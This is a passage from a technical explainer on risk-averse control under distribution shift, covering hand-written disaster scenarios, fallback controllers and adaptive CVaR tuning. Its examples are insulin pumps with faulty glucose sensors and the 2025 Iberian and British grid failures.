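New populations raise the same difficulty. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths* reports that about 60 of the more than 700 injuries known at the time, and none of the deaths, occurred in the United States. The difference may be due to the number of faulty sensors sold elsewhere, or to how people use the sensors and report problems. Either way, an estimate of harm based only on American users would have been a poor guide to the rest of the world. The designer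 needs new records for a new country or age group, and should treat the old budget as unsupported until those records exist.

### Scenarios written by hand

When the records contain no example of a danger, someone has to specify one by hand. The simplest way is to add it to the nominal model with a small probability.

A grid simulator might include a national blackout on the Spanish scale at a frequency of one day in 20 years. At a tail level of 5%, the adversary can raise that frequency to at most 0.27% of days. But if supply returns steadily over 16 hours, the lost energy is about 205,000 MWh, so the blackout still adds around 560 MWh to the average over the worst 5% of days. A loss this large can dominate the tail even when its probability is tiny. The blackout would occur only once in 7,300 simulated days of training, so training needs the importance sampling described earlier.

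The probability of one day in 20 years is a guess, and the result is proportional to it. A mixed objective makes the guess explicit:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)+\lambda\,\max_j L_j$$

Here L_j is the expected loss in the j-th scenario on the list, and λ is the weight on the worst of them. The designer prepares for an opponent who may move a share λ of all episodes into any one scenario and distort the rest within the usual budget. Suppose policy A has a CVaR of 50 MWh and loses 2,000 MWh in its worst scenario, while policy B has a CVaR of 80 MWh and loses 600 MWh. Policy B is better for any λ above 2.1%. An operator may find it easier to decide whether the smaller worst-scenario loss justifies an extra 30 MWh of CVaR than to estimate the probability of an event nobody has seen.

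Mixing objectives can complicate training. Nie and colleagues use a similar weighted sum of ordinary performance and performance under attack, and note that the two objectives sometimes push the policy's parameters in opposite directions. When that happens, their algorithm removes the part of each update that works against the other objective.

A list of disturbances can include only those its writers think of. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, no earlier blackout in continental Europe had involved a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage, so a list of past incidents would have omitted it, although its individual elements were familiar. Checking what would trip each protective device, and how that trip would affect the others, gives a better chance of finding such a chain.

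### Fallback controllers

A fallback is a simple rule that takes over from the learned policy when something looks wrong. Automatic load shedding serves as a fallback on a power grid, and it worked in Britain. Ofgem reports that it cut off 892 MW, about 4% of demand, and that the frequency then rose back above 48.8 Hz within a fifth of a second. All 1.15 million affected customers had power again within 45 minutes.

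The same kind of load-shedding scheme failed in Spain and Portugal because it was designed for a shortage of power. Even in Britain it gave less relief than expected. Demand on the transmission system fell by only 350 MW, which indicates that about 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same time. A fallback depends on assumptions about what has gone wrong, so the designer should test it on the same scenarios as the policy.

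Fallbacks can also cause harm by acting when nothing is seriously wrong. On the same afternoon, 29 trains near London shut themselves down when the grid frequency fell below 49 Hz. Twenty-two of them could not restart until a technician arrived, which Ofgem names as the main cause of disruption on the lines into King's Cross and St Pancras.

The usual precaution in an insulin pump is to stop insulin when the sensor reads low. With one of the recalled sensors, that rule would repeatedly withhold insulin from a person whose glucose was normal or high. The fallback should not depend on the component that may have failed. When the readings don't match the recorded insulin and meals, the pump could return to the fixed background dose set by a clinician and request a finger-prick test.

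### Resetting caution from observed losses

A designer can also use the record of real losses to adjust the controller after release. Britain does this manually through its frequency assessment, but the process is slow. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026) cancels the 2026 report because NESO needs about six months to prepare each one and was still revising the previous one. The next report is due by 1 April 2027.

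Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, make the adjustment automatic. The controller has one setting u, where a lower value means more caution. After each episode t with loss Z_t, the method computes a score from the minimisation formula and moves the setting:

$$S_t=w_t+\frac{(Z_t-w_t)^+}{\alpha},\qquad u_{t+1}=u_t-\gamma\,(S_t-z)$$

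Here z is the CVaR target and γ is the step size. A second update estimates the loss level w_t as episodes arrive.

For the pump, the setting u could select among policies trained at different tail levels. Suppose the tail level is 5%, the target is 14.4 minutes, the step is 0.05 and w_t has settled at zero, with losses measured as a fraction of the 1,440 minutes in a day. A day with 72 minutes below 54 mg/dL then has a score of 1 and lowers u by 0.0495. Each day without lows raises u by 0.0005, so it takes 99 such days to offset the bad one. The setting therefore holds steady if one day in 100 is this bad and the rest have no lows, which is the most that the CVaR limit permits.

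Chen and colleagues prove that, over T episodes, the CVaR of the losses that occurred exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T. The proof assumes nothing about the source of the losses, so the result covers drift, new populations and even a deliberate opponent. None of the fixed budgets can give this guarantee. They tested the method on filtering toxic replies from a language model and on dividing money between shares and Treasury bonds from 1991 to 2025, both at a tail level of 15%. CVaR stayed close to its target in both tests, with modest rises in crises such as 2008. They did not test the method on clinical or grid problems.

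The constant in the guarantee is large at small tail levels. At 5%, the proof bounds the gap at about 114/√T times the largest possible loss, plus a smaller term, where T is the number of patient-days. With data from one patient, the guarantee would rule out nothing for about 13,000 days, or 36 years. Reducing the gap to 14.4 minutes takes about 130 million patient-days. A maker with 100,000 users collects that many in three and a half years, but the guarantee then applies to the pooled tail, so it can hold even if one patient does badly every day. These are worst-case figures, and the method settled much faster in the tests.

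The guarantee also does not limit when the losses occur. Over 10,000 days, the worst 5% is 500 days. Five whole days below 54 mg/dL, with no lows on any other day, would give a CVaR of exactly 14.4 minutes and meet the target. This holds even if the five days are consecutive, which few patients would survive.

The proof also assumes that turning the setting down far enough reduces the loss to its minimum. A language model can satisfy this by declining to answer. A pump that gives no insulin avoids low blood sugar, but the patient eventually dies from lack of insulin. No level of reserve would have guaranteed that Spain avoided an overvoltage. The investment test doesn't strictly fit either, since its most cautious setting holds only Treasury bonds, which can also lose money.

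The method also needs accurate loss measurements. One of the recalled sensors would have reported lows that never happened. The method would have responded by lowering the setting, which means less insulin for someone who may already have had too little. Scoring the controller with occasional blood tests, rather than with the sensor it doses from, avoids this error.

Grid blackouts are too rare to guide the setting, because it would change only after a disaster. An operator could instead give the method the daily deficit from the lost-load example, which helps against shortages that build up from the same causes as the near misses. The daily deficit would not have shown the voltage problem in Spain, because the country had enough generation until plants began to disconnect.
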